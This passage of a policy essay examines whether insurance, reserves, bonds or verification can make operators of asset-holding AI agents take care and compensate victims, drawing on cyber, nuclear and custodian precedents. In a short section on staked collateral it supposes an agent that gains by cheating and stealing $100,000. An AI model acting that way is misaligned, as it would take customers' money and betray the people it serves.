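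Other studies are less encouraging. Trout also cites strong evidence that buying car insurance makes drivers less careful, and research showing that insurers who cover company directors often fail to take steps that would prevent misconduct. Insurance sometimes increased the harm from frequent, minor pollution and at best reduced it slightly, but it seems to have reduced serious accidents such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks.

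Most of an agent's wrong payments would be small and routine, like minor pollution. An insurer has little reason to investigate each one.

Deductibles are meant to keep customers careful, but Abraham and Schwarcz object that a deductible is just the uninsured part of a loss. An operator that pays the first $2,000 of every loss guards that $2,000 as an uninsured operator would, so insurance isn't the reason for its care. Trout concedes that they have a point but replies that even a small deductible can have a large effect, because people don't adjust their precautions in proportion to the amount at stake. To avoid losing $2,000, an operator may add an approval step that also prevents a $50,000 loss.

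### When insurers can save money without reducing harm

An insurer has a financial reason to reduce only the losses it pays for. Ben-Shahar and Logue acknowledge this for first-party car insurance, which pays for the policyholder's own injuries. A heavy vehicle protects its occupants but does more damage to whatever it hits, so first-party insurance encourages people to buy one. A liability insurer pays for injuries the policyholder causes to others, so it has a reason to charge owners of heavy vehicles more.

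But liability insurers can also save money by making their customers harder to sue. Trout cites research finding that insurers covering employment claims mostly coached employers to avoid lawsuits rather than to improve the workplace. After a cyberattack, insurers sometimes provide lawyers who prevent investigators from sharing their findings with the company, because the findings could become evidence of negligence. The company is then less likely to lose in court, but it learns less about how to prevent the next attack.

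Clearer laws can reduce this problem. In the 1910s, US states made employers responsible for injuries at work, regardless of fault. Once the law had settled who paid, insurers had more to gain from preventing injuries than from arguing about blame. Trout reports that insurers then used inspectors and safety engineers, and that injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery was also improving, so the fall was not all due to insurers.

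That argument can apply under most of the law on AI agents. Where an operator is liable only for negligence, courts tend to compare it with the rest of its industry. An insurer gains by bringing its worst customers up to the usual standard, but may lose by raising that standard, since doing so would expose its other customers to lawsuits. If nearly every operator lets agents pay new recipients without review, an insurer has little reason to help establish that this is careless.

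Insurance can also encourage crime by outsiders, the problem named in the title of *Third Party Moral Hazard* (2019). Trout gives the example of kidnappers, who may prefer an insured victim because they expect a larger ransom. Insurers in the main kidnap insurance markets have worked hard to counter this, and scholars think they succeed partly because only a few firms sell this insurance.

### Does competition help or hurt?

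Ben-Shahar and Logue expect competition to spread good precautions. An insurer that discovers a cheap precaution can require it, cut the premium by more than the precaution costs the customer, and take business from its rivals.

Abraham and Schwarcz answer that rivals can copy what an insurer learns. Suppose an insurer spends $800,000 learning that changing one setting in a popular wallet halves fraud. Its 1,000 customers have expected fraud losses of $1,000 each, so the change saves it $500,000 in the current policy year. At renewal, rivals that did no research require the same setting and lower their prices. The first insurer has to match those prices, so it never recovers the other $300,000. If ten insurers of that size had shared the research, each would have paid $80,000 to save $500,000.

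Some evidence supports this objection. Trout cites studies in which insurers with a monopoly invested more in preventing losses, and notes that the most prominent successes nearly all involve mutuals. Competition can also lower insurers' existing standards. When insurers are cutting prices to win customers, an underwriter who insists on an expensive control may lose the customer to one who doesn't.

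Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat go further in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, arguing that each insurer benefits in the short term from making its own customers safer, but that insurers as a group need risk to persist because nobody buys insurance against a danger that has disappeared. Competition gives customers some protection, because an insurer that allowed its own customers' losses to grow would pay all the extra claims itself but share any future demand with its rivals.

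### Electrical standards, anaesthesia and nuclear power

Supporters of regulation by insurance often cite electrical safety. Trout and colleagues report that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new fire hazards of electrical equipment. The laboratory tested products, and insurers treated its mark as a sign that a product was insurable. Governments later wrote the mark into law.

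Fire codes have a similar history. According to CSIS, fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes become law only when a state or local government adopts them. Insurers then grade how strictly each community enforces its code and use the grades to set prices.

These cases are good evidence that insurers can write a useful standard before a government does, but weaker evidence that insurance alone makes people safer. Manufacturers would have learned to make better equipment anyway. Insurers supplied much of the technical knowledge, but governments did much of the enforcement, and legislation extended the rules to people whose insurers had never asked about them.

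After anaesthetists' malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began to pool confidential records of closed claims in the Closed Claims Project. They used these records to work out which practices would prevent injuries, and anaesthetists who adopted these practices paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Trout and colleagues report that anaesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s.

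During the same period, hospitals began to use better monitoring equipment. Pulse oximeters measure the oxygen in a patient's blood, and capnographs measure the carbon dioxide in each breath. Both can warn of a breathing problem before it causes brain damage. If this equipment alone had cut deaths fivefold, then training, drugs, insurance and everything else combined would only have had to halve them to produce the full tenfold fall.

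The two explanations overlap, because claims records can show which injuries a monitor would have prevented, and a discount can help pay for the monitor. But comparing two decades cannot separate them. A better test would compare hospitals whose insurers offered the discount with similar hospitals whose insurers didn't. Trout and colleagues also report that deaths and permanent brain damage fell from 56% of claims to 32%. Safer care could explain this drop, but so could an increase in claims for minor injuries.

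The pooled records are probably the insurers' clearest contribution. One hospital might see a particular fatal error once in ten years and think it was a freak event, while an insurer with records from hundreds of hospitals can recognise a pattern.

In nuclear power, insurers had the money and expertise to inspect their customers. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, plant operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and accredit their training. The operators' mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, gives discounts for good results. A separate insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers and bases premiums partly on their inspections. Trout reports that serious safety incidents have since fallen by more than 90%.

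Insurers had also judged the risk better than the government. They estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report of the time estimated one per 20,000 years. For a fleet of 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate implies an incident every four years and the government's implies one every 200 years.

However, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators knew that another accident could turn the public against every plant. Insurance worked alongside a powerful public regulator, so its record is not evidence that it could have replaced one. The industry also had a small number of large plants. Frontier AI developers who formed a mutual might resemble that industry, but thousands of operators with small wallets would not.

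People who use these precedents to argue for AI insurance often have a financial interest in it. Besides Trout, three co-authors of *Underwriting the Agent Economy* work for AIUC, which sells insurance for agents, and others work for insurers and brokers. AIUC's founders also wrote a popular version of the argument with Trout, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. Trout states that the research for the 2025 article predates the job and that the company did not fund it. The article also accepts many of the sceptics' points. These interests are a reason to be more careful with claims about what insurance caused than with the dates and figures.

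### What happened in cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for agents, because insurers had to judge fast-changing software under attack from intelligent opponents. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, describe a meeting that the US Department of Homeland Security held in October 2012 to find ways to expand the market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which defences worked, give discounts for them, and update their demands every year. (Schwarcz also co-wrote the 2022 critique of Ben-Shahar and Logue.)

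The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that it did little to improve customers' security. Insurers relied on questionnaires about measures such as encryption and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts.

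Better checks would have cost money and annoyed customers. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) reports that brokers and clients pressed insurers to keep assessments light. Most insurers set premiums mainly by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that spent $200,000 on security might not get a lower premium.

Insurers also learned less from claims than officials had hoped. Their records often did not show which defences a victim had, partly because the lawyers who oversaw investigations did not want that written down. Attackers changed their methods, too. Claims for ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, rose so sharply in 2019 and 2020 that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

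Insurers' losses remained high in 2021, and many insurers began to require multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' caution with helping to make such measures standard. This is the best evidence from cyber insurance that insurers can change behaviour, since companies that wanted cover had to adopt a specific, useful control. But regulators and software suppliers were also promoting it, so insurers probably sped up its adoption rather than caused it.

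Insurers also acted late. Trout and colleagues argue that they could have limited the surge in ransomware by agreeing on minimum requirements sooner, and that price competition had weakened underwriters' bargaining power. The sceptics make much the same point about competition.

An insurer's breach rate can fall without any company becoming safer. Suppose half of 100 companies use multi-factor authentication and have a 1% yearly chance of a serious breach, while the other half don't and have a 3% chance, so the average is 2%. If an insurer that covered all 100 stops covering the second half, the rate among its customers drops to 1%. If the rejected companies change nothing, the average across all 100 is still 2%. If half of the rejected companies adopt the control to get cover, and it lowers their risk to 1%, the average falls to 1.5%. The insurer's breach rate is 1% in both cases, so we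 can't tell from it whether any company became safer.

Profits are no better as a measure. Trout notes that cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims in 2017, even though the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, and that the ratio has returned to normal since the ransomware surge. This shows that insurers can price the market as a whole. But an insurer with $700 million of claims on $1 billion of premiums can halve its ratio by doubling its prices, without preventing any breaches. Trout accepts that the figures are weak evidence of how well insurers price individual customers.

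Trout attributes the losses of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, which insurers failed to foresee. The pandemic may explain why attacks increased, but secure logins would have stopped some of them whatever the cause.

A convincing test would follow similar companies with and without insurance and count all their breaches, including uninsured ones. Schwarcz and Wolff instead rely mainly on how insurers behave, and Trout on how much they pay out. Theory also gives little reassurance, since in a mathematical model described in *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (2017), insurance lowers total spending on security and so increases the number of active attackers.

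Insurers may be overcoming some of the old weaknesses. Trout reports that they now scan customers' systems continuously, often with help from cloud providers, instead of relying on an annual form. A scan can find an exposed server or outdated software during the policy, while the insurer still has time to act, but it can't show whether an employee will approve a fraudulent payment.

CSIS says that underwriters' demands determined what corporate cybersecurity looked like in practice, but that the market never developed a way to verify the information customers provided. Both can be true, because companies bought the products insurers asked about, and insurers often could not tell whether those products worked.

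### What an agent's insurer would try to prevent

Suppose an agent's wallet holds $50,000. Its operator has a first-party policy with a limit of $20,000 and a deductible of $2,000. The policy excludes failures of the underlying AI model, and the operator has no liability cover.

| What happens | Total loss | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster persuades the agent to send $10,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 |
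| A thief empties the wallet | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| A fault in the model makes the agent send $10,000 to the wrong address | $10,000 | $0 |
| The agent spends $30,000 from a stranger's account | $30,000 | $0 |

The insurer has a good reason to prevent the fraud, and might require a list of approved recipients. It has less reason to limit the theft, because a cap that reduced the loss from $50,000 to $22,000 would save the operator $28,000 but the insurer would still pay $20,000. The operator can see this and may set the cap itself, so the insurer's indifference does limited harm.

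Cyber insurance has a similar gap on a much larger scale. Trout and colleagues report that companies with cyber cover recover only 28% of their losses in an average breach. An insurer covering that share saves about $280,000 by preventing a $1 million breach, so it would lose money by spending $400,000 on a precaution, even though the precaution would prevent $1 million in losses.

Excluding a risk often costs an insurer less than reducing it. If insurers exclude failures of the underlying model, as Trout and colleagues advise for now, they gain little by pressing developers to improve the model. Insurers would then do the least to prevent model failures, which are also the risk that operators have the least control over.

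CSIS calls the spread of AI exclusions regulation "by withdrawal", on the grounds that many companies cannot do business without insurance. Exclusions might make a bank or a hospital stop using an agent, but they would have little effect on a trader with a $10,000 wallet, who can trade without insurance. CSIS also concedes that insurers are not democratically accountable and need not consider any public interest beyond their own losses.

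Even a successful precaution can move harm instead of reducing it. Trout notes that when one company improves its security, attackers may turn to another. If every wallet an insurer covers requires approval for new recipients, fraudsters may target wallets that don't. The insurer's claims would fall, but the total stolen might hardly change.

The evidence supports a limited role for insurers of AI agents. They could make wallet providers adopt caps, approved lists and secure logins, because they can check these controls once for thousands of customers and would save money on claims. They could also pool records of failures, as malpractice insurers did. A certificate such as AIUC-1 could help if insurers tied it to the product's actual limits and repeated the tests after updates. Insurers are much less likely to improve the AI model's judgement, which is harder to measure and easier to exclude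 from cover.

These incentives don't extend to very large harms. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt a company and exhaust its insurance, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse it gets. A developer with $1 billion of assets and $300 million of cover loses everything whether it causes $2 billion of harm or $200 billion, and its insurer pays $300 million either way. Both would still want to make the disaster less likely, but neither would pay extra to limit its size.

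The outcome for the stranger whose $30,000 the agent spent depends on the law. If the operator has to repay the money, it has a reason to buy liability cover, and the liability insurer has a reason to restrict which accounts the agent can reach. If the stranger has no claim, or can never find out whose agent it was, neither the operator nor the insurer bears the loss. Weil and Arnold (2025) warned a Californian working group on AI policy that insurance without liability would not make companies bear the costs they impose on others.

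## Should agents that hold assets be required to carry insurance?

Making operators liable achieves little if they cannot pay. Suppose an operator with $20,000 in assets runs an agent that could lose $100,000 of a customer's money. The yearly chance of that loss is 4%, and an approval system costing $1,000 a year would cut it to 1%. The system would prevent $3,000 of expected losses a year, three times its cost. But the operator can never pay more than $20,000, so the system saves it only 3% of $20,000, or $600 a year. That is less than the system costs, so the operator doesn't buy it.

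A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay what a court orders it to pay. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Such a company tends to take too little care, and it has little reason to buy liability insurance because much of the premium would cover losses it could otherwise leave with its victims.

Compulsory insurance can solve the problem if the insurer can see which operators have the approval system. Before loading, $100,000 of cover would cost $4,000 a year without the system and $1,000 with it, so the operator would spend $1,000 on the system to save $3,000 in premiums. If the insurer can't tell who has the system, installing it doesn't lower the operator's premium.

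In that case a mandate could even make some operators less careful. An uninsured operator with $50,000 would install the system because it saves them $1,500 a year, but the same operator with full insurance would not. A deductible of more than about $33,000 would restore the incentive, but the operator with $20,000 couldn't pay it.

The argument for requiring insurance concerns harm to other people, so it applies to agents that hold customers' money, can reach other people's accounts, or can run up debts. An operator whose agent holds only the operator's own money already bears the whole loss and can decide for itself whether to insure.

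### Requirements without a statute

Governments have long made people insure against harm to others. Massachusetts began requiring it of drivers in 1927, and CSIS notes that every other US state except New Hampshire eventually followed. According to CSIS, business customers also routinely refuse to deal with suppliers who cannot prove that they have the relevant insurance.

Oil tankers show how powerful an insurance requirement can be. Nearly all major oil terminals admit only ships with insurance against spills, collisions and injuries. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off that insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude. The ships could no longer unload, so their owners stopped taking Iranian cargoes and the country's exports fell sharply.

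A wallet provider or payment network could enforce an insurance requirement by keeping every AI agent's spending cap below $100,000 until the operator showed proof of insurance. Customers could also check for themselves. *Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2026) proposes that an agent present proof of active cover when it offers a service, so that each customer can insist on a minimum amount or a particular insurer.

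Insurance requirements set by private companies, such as wallet providers, can take effect faster than a law and can reach operators abroad. However, a wallet provider that loses customers to a less demanding rival may drop its requirement. It may also require cover that protects only itself and not the people whose money the agent handles. An agent with its own key can avoid the requirement, because it can pay any address on a blockchain without a wallet provider's help.

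### What custodians must have in 2026

Custodians and exchanges already face legal duties of this kind. The table shows what five sets of rules would require of a firm that holds $1 billion for its customers, 98% of it in cold storage.

| Place | Rule | What the firm would need |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | Compensation arrangement for 50% of assets in cold storage and 100% of the rest | $510 million |
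| Dubai | Crime insurance for hot wallets, plus professional indemnity and directors' and officers' insurance | Crime cover for the $20 million in hot wallets |
| Japan | The firm's own coins, matching those in customers' hot wallets in type and amount | $20 million of coins |
| European Union | Own funds, insurance or a comparable guarantee | €2 million, if its fixed overheads are €8 million a year |
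| New York | A surety bond or a trust account in dollars | Whatever amount the regulator accepts |

Hong Kong's rule is by far the most demanding. The Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) has applied it to trading platforms since 2023, along with a requirement to keep 98% of customers' assets in cold storage. A platform can meet the rule with insurance, a bank guarantee, money or crypto set aside on trust, or a mixture. The insurer may be a captive, which leaves the loss within the platform's group. The platform must compare the arrangement with the value of customers' assets every day, and top it up if a lasting rise in prices leaves it short.

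About $490 million of the $510 million relates to cold storage, the safer part. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *Conclusion to the regulatory requirements for the virtual asset trading platform operators*, the SFC had already reduced this burden by lowering the threshold for cold storage to 50%, because platforms had to keep so much in cold storage anyway.

Dubai comes closest to a pure insurance mandate. The *Company Rulebook* (2025) of the emirate's Virtual Assets Regulatory Authority (VARA) requires firms to buy three kinds of cover from a regulated insurer. One policy can cover a whole corporate group, but it must name the licensed firm and state how much cover that firm has. If a firm proves that it cannot meet the requirement, VARA can specify another form of protection as a condition of the licence.

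Japan allows firms to keep up to 5% of customers' assets in hot wallets and requires them to hold matching coins of their own in cold storage. This reserve rises in value with the coins it protects, unlike an insurance limit set in dollars.

Article 67 of the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation serves a different purpose. It requires a custodian to have at least €125,000 or a quarter of its yearly fixed overheads, whichever is higher, which might pay for an orderly closure but hardly for a large theft. Article 75 makes custodians liable for losses attributable to them, up to the market value of the lost assets. The judgment-proof problem could therefore arise on a large scale, with a custodian owing its customers €500 million while legally holding only €2 million to pay them.

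### Did firms find cover, and did it change their controls?

The insurance market could probably supply part of what Hong Kong asked for. In 2022, Aon's executive described capacity of $900 million for cold storage and $75 million for hot wallets. At that capacity, a platform holding up to about $1.8 billion for customers could have bought all the cover it needed. A larger platform would also have needed some of its own money or a bank guarantee.

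A policy can provide enough cover in dollars without covering every cause of loss. The SFC's rule applies to losses from hacking, theft, fraud and the platform's own default, including gross negligence, but policies commonly exclude some of these. A platform could buy specie cover for half of its cold storage and still be unable to claim if attackers deceived its signers, as they did at Bybit.

Binance's loss exceeded all the cover it could have bought, so an exchange of its size would be unable to meet Dubai's requirement to insure everything in hot wallets. It would have to rely on VARA's exception, which means the firms with the most assets at risk would be the least likely to have an outside insurer.

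The effect of insurance requirements on firms' controls is hard to isolate. Hong Kong's and Dubai's rules both reward cold storage. Moving $1 million from a hot wallet to cold storage halves the compensation Hong Kong requires for that sum and removes it from Dubai's compulsory crime cover. But Hong Kong also requires platforms to keep 98% of assets offline, so a high share in cold storage there doesn't show whether insurers influenced firms.

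The SFC reviewed platforms' controls and found that basic controls were generally in place but some platforms' responses were inadequate, according to the law firm Timothy Loh's *Circular to licensed virtual asset trading platform operators on custody*. In August 2025, two years after the compensation rule took effect, the SFC issued minimum standards for custody. It evidently did not expect insurers, or the platforms' own money at stake, to produce good controls without such standards.

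Hong Kong has also begun to loosen its numerical rules. In its *ASPIRe roadmap for Hong Kong's virtual asset market* (February 2025), the SFC acknowledged that a rigid ratio for cold storage can delay customers' withdrawals and raise costs, and proposed letting firms adapt their storage and compensation to their own business. Meanwhile, Hong Kong has made more use of reserves. Since November 2025, a platform that shares its order book with foreign affiliates has had to keep a local reserve fund on trust to compensate clients (Withers, *ASPIRe to deliver*, 2026).

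Whether independent custodians will have to carry insurance is still undecided. The law firm Withers says the government contemplates compulsory insurance or equivalent compensation in its plans for a custodian licence. *FSTB and SFC consult on proposed licensing regimes for virtual asset advisers*, by the law firm Reed Smith, says only that the SFC will consider insurance among other requirements.

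The bill reached its second reading on 2 December 2026. It would let the SFC set licence conditions and write the detailed rules later, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報) report *虛擬資產丨許正宇動議二讀條例草案 交易等須獲證監發牌* (2026). Withers gives the planned minimum share capital as HK$10 million (about $1.3 million). For a custodian holding $1 billion of customers' assets, that is 0.13% of those assets, so customers' protection against theft will depend on compensation rules the SFC has yet to write.

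### Testing a $100,000 rule

A law might require $100,000 of insurance for any agent able to move more than $100,000. It would have to set the period over which transfers are counted, because a wallet that is refilled can send far more than its balance. It would also have to add up the amounts that all of one operator's agents can move. Otherwise, an operator with $900,000 could give ten agents $90,000 each and insure none of them.

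Some operators would lower their agents' caps to $99,000 to avoid the rule, which would be a good result because those agents could then lose less. An agent able to move $5 million, however, would carry cover for only 2% of that amount. A minimum that rose with the agent's cap would protect customers better, but the largest operators would then need more than $50 million of cover, the most that specialist AI policies offer.

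The law would need to specify the terms of the policy as well as the amount. An operator that only wants to comply will buy the cheapest policy, which may exclude most of what an agent does wrong. CSIS cites an exclusion that W.R. Berkley filed for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a claimant's lawyer could remove the defendant's cover by mentioning AI in the complaint.

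Compulsory motor insurance laws often limit an insurer's right to deny payment to an injured third party on the grounds that the driver broke the policy's conditions. The insurer pays and then tries to recover the money from the driver. A similar rule for agents would protect customers whose operator had switched off an approval step the policy required. It would also raise premiums, because an insurer could rarely recover its money from an operator with only $20,000.

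**Who buys the policy.** The operator is the natural buyer because it decides what the agent may do and knows whose money the agent holds. But an insurer can't study thousands of small operators individually. A wallet provider's software enforces the caps, so the provider could instead buy a group policy and charge for it in its fees. Each operator would need a separate limit, much as Dubai requires for companies in a group, or one widespread flaw could use up the shared cover.

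Hong Kong's regulator can approve each platform's coverage arrangement because it licenses only a small number of platforms, but no regulator could do that for every operator of an agent. A wallet provider could instead check for insurance automatically. It would refuse to set an agent's cap above $100,000 until it received a signed confirmation from an insurer, and it would lower the cap if the policy lapsed. Otherwise, an operator could buy a policy, raise the cap, then cancel a week later and keep the higher cap.

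A developer can self-host an agent by putting a raw key in its configuration. This requires no wallet provider, and the agent's payments look the same on the blockchain as a person's. The authorities would probably discover that the agent was uninsured only after a loss. They could fine the operator, but a fine does not deter someone who already owes more than they can pay. An insurance requirement would therefore miss many of the riskiest agents, and it could push more operators to use raw keys by making hosted wallets more expensive.

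**Foreign agents.** An operator in one country may use a wallet provider in a second and serve customers in a third. As with tankers, a government could place the duty on businesses in its jurisdiction, forbidding licensed exchanges and payment companies from serving uninsured agents, wherever the agents' operators live. The rule would apply when an agent turned tokens into dollars or paid a merchant through a card network, but not when it traded with another self-hosted wallet.

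If insurers will not sell the cover, a strict mandate becomes a ban, and the insurers decide who may run an agent. CSIS reports that more than 60 groups of property and casualty insurers have filed to adopt AI exclusions. Verisk, the company behind ISO's standard wordings, confirmed in July 2026 that it was considering new ones for AI agents. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect fears about insurability to "prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", because insurers are already paying some AI claims under existing policies and a dedicated market should develop as it did for cyber risks. They may well be right in the long run, but a law that took effect before that market existed would still force operators to shut down.

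US states make auto insurers share out the drivers whom none of them wants to insure. These drivers' premiums rarely cover the full cost of insuring them, so other customers pay part of it. This arrangement is harder to justify for trading agents, because their operators can lower the cap instead.

### Other ways to make operators pay or take care

The American measures that CSIS recommends rely on audits and verification rather than requiring agents to be insured. Governments could also require operators to hold money in reserve, or could regulate the agents directly.

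A reserve solves the judgment-proof problem without an insurer because it puts the operator's own money at stake, and it works even when nobody can observe how careful the operator is. But if the operator's capital has to earn 10% a year, holding $100,000 idle costs $10,000 a year, on top of any losses. Under the earlier assumptions for 10,000 insured wallets, $100,000 of insurance costs about $1,030 if losses are independent and $6,400 if one flaw can empty half the wallets. Insurance is cheaper in both cases, but correlated losses remove most of its advantage.

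A surety bond is a promise by a third company, the surety, to pay customers if the operator fails to. New York accepts these bonds from crypto firms. Unlike an insurer, the surety claims back from the operator whatever it pays out, so an operator that has assets stays careful. To protect itself, the surety examines the operator's finances and may demand collateral. The bond gives customers a solvent party to claim against, but a surety is likely to turn away the operator with $20,000 whether or not its agent is safe.

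Hu and Chen propose to replace some of this paperwork with staked collateral, money that software locks up and can confiscate. An insurer, which may itself be an AI agent, posts the stake for the agent it covers in exchange for a premium and private access to the agent's logs. If the insurer refuses a customer's claim, both can post a bond and send the dispute to an independent verifier. If the verifier upholds the claim, the customer gets paid from the stake and the insurer loses its bond.

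They prove that the agent behaves honestly and the insurer pays every valid claim under three conditions:

- The insurer's stake is at least as large as the customer's loss.
- The agent's deductible plus the value of its future business exceeds what it could gain by cheating.
- Twice the customer's loss plus the bond exceeds the verifier's fee, so that a customer with a valid claim will pursue it.

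The second condition can easily fail for an agent's wallet. An agent with a $10,000 deductible and $30,000 of future business has $40,000 to lose, so it would gain by stealing $100,000. Its developer could then start again under a new name. The third condition rules out many small claims. With a $300 bond and a $1,000 fee, a customer who lost $200 would not pursue the claim.

The proof also assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake, although Hu and Chen acknowledge that agents' tasks are varied, private and often ambiguous. And it assumes that misbehaviour is deliberate. A stake may deter a dishonest developer, but it will not stop an agent from misreading a decimal point or accepting a forged invoice.

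Full collateral is both safe and expensive because the insurer must lock up enough money to pay every claim at once. For the 1,000 wallets of $100,000 in the first section's example, that is $100 million, about 50 times what a conventional insurer would need if losses were independent. But if a single flaw emptied every wallet, only the full stake would cover the losses, assuming it had kept its value and the flaw had not affected the contract holding it.

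CSIS would rather have governments license independent verification organisations, expert bodies that check AI systems against measurable standards. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, funded the CSIS paper. Connecticut has passed a law that lets the state license up to five verifiers in a voluntary pilot from July 2027. If someone sues an operator whose system has passed, courts will give the verification weight as evidence in the operator's favour.

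Gabriel Weil objects that developers will choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks chose credit rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2007–08. CSIS replies that a state will license the verifiers, that their staff may not own shares in the companies they check, and that an insurer relying on their work still risks its own money. Licensing should help, but a verifier that depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient even if its staff own no shares.

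An Ohio bill would create a more serious problem for agents that hold assets by presuming that a verified company is not liable for harms in the category its verifier checked. A victim could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the company committed intentional misconduct, misled the verifier or concealed risks. If a verified agent mistakenly sent a customer's $100,000 to the wrong address, the customer could lose the right to compensation. The operator's liability insurer would then have less to pay and less reason to prevent such mistakes. Verification would work better as a condition for cheaper insurance than as a replacement for liability.

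Direct safety rules avoid the need to find an insurer or prove fault. A law could require every wallet provider to enforce a cap that the agent cannot change, and to let the owner revoke the agent's access without its cooperation. A regulator can test a provider's software once for all its customers. But fixed numerical limits can become outdated, as the SFC found with its cold-storage ratio, and a cap does not compensate anyone for money that is still lost.

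A narrower duty could tie the cap to the operator's ability to pay. It would apply to operators that hold other people's money through a wallet provider. The provider would keep each operator's total possible loss within the sum of its insurance, any bank guarantee and the money it had set aside in trust. The operator with $20,000 could put that money in trust and accept a $20,000 cap, which the provider would raise again only after someone had checked the agent's payments. To let its agent move $100,000, the operator would need another $80,000 or an insurer to cover the difference. If no insurer would, the agent could keep working at the lower cap.
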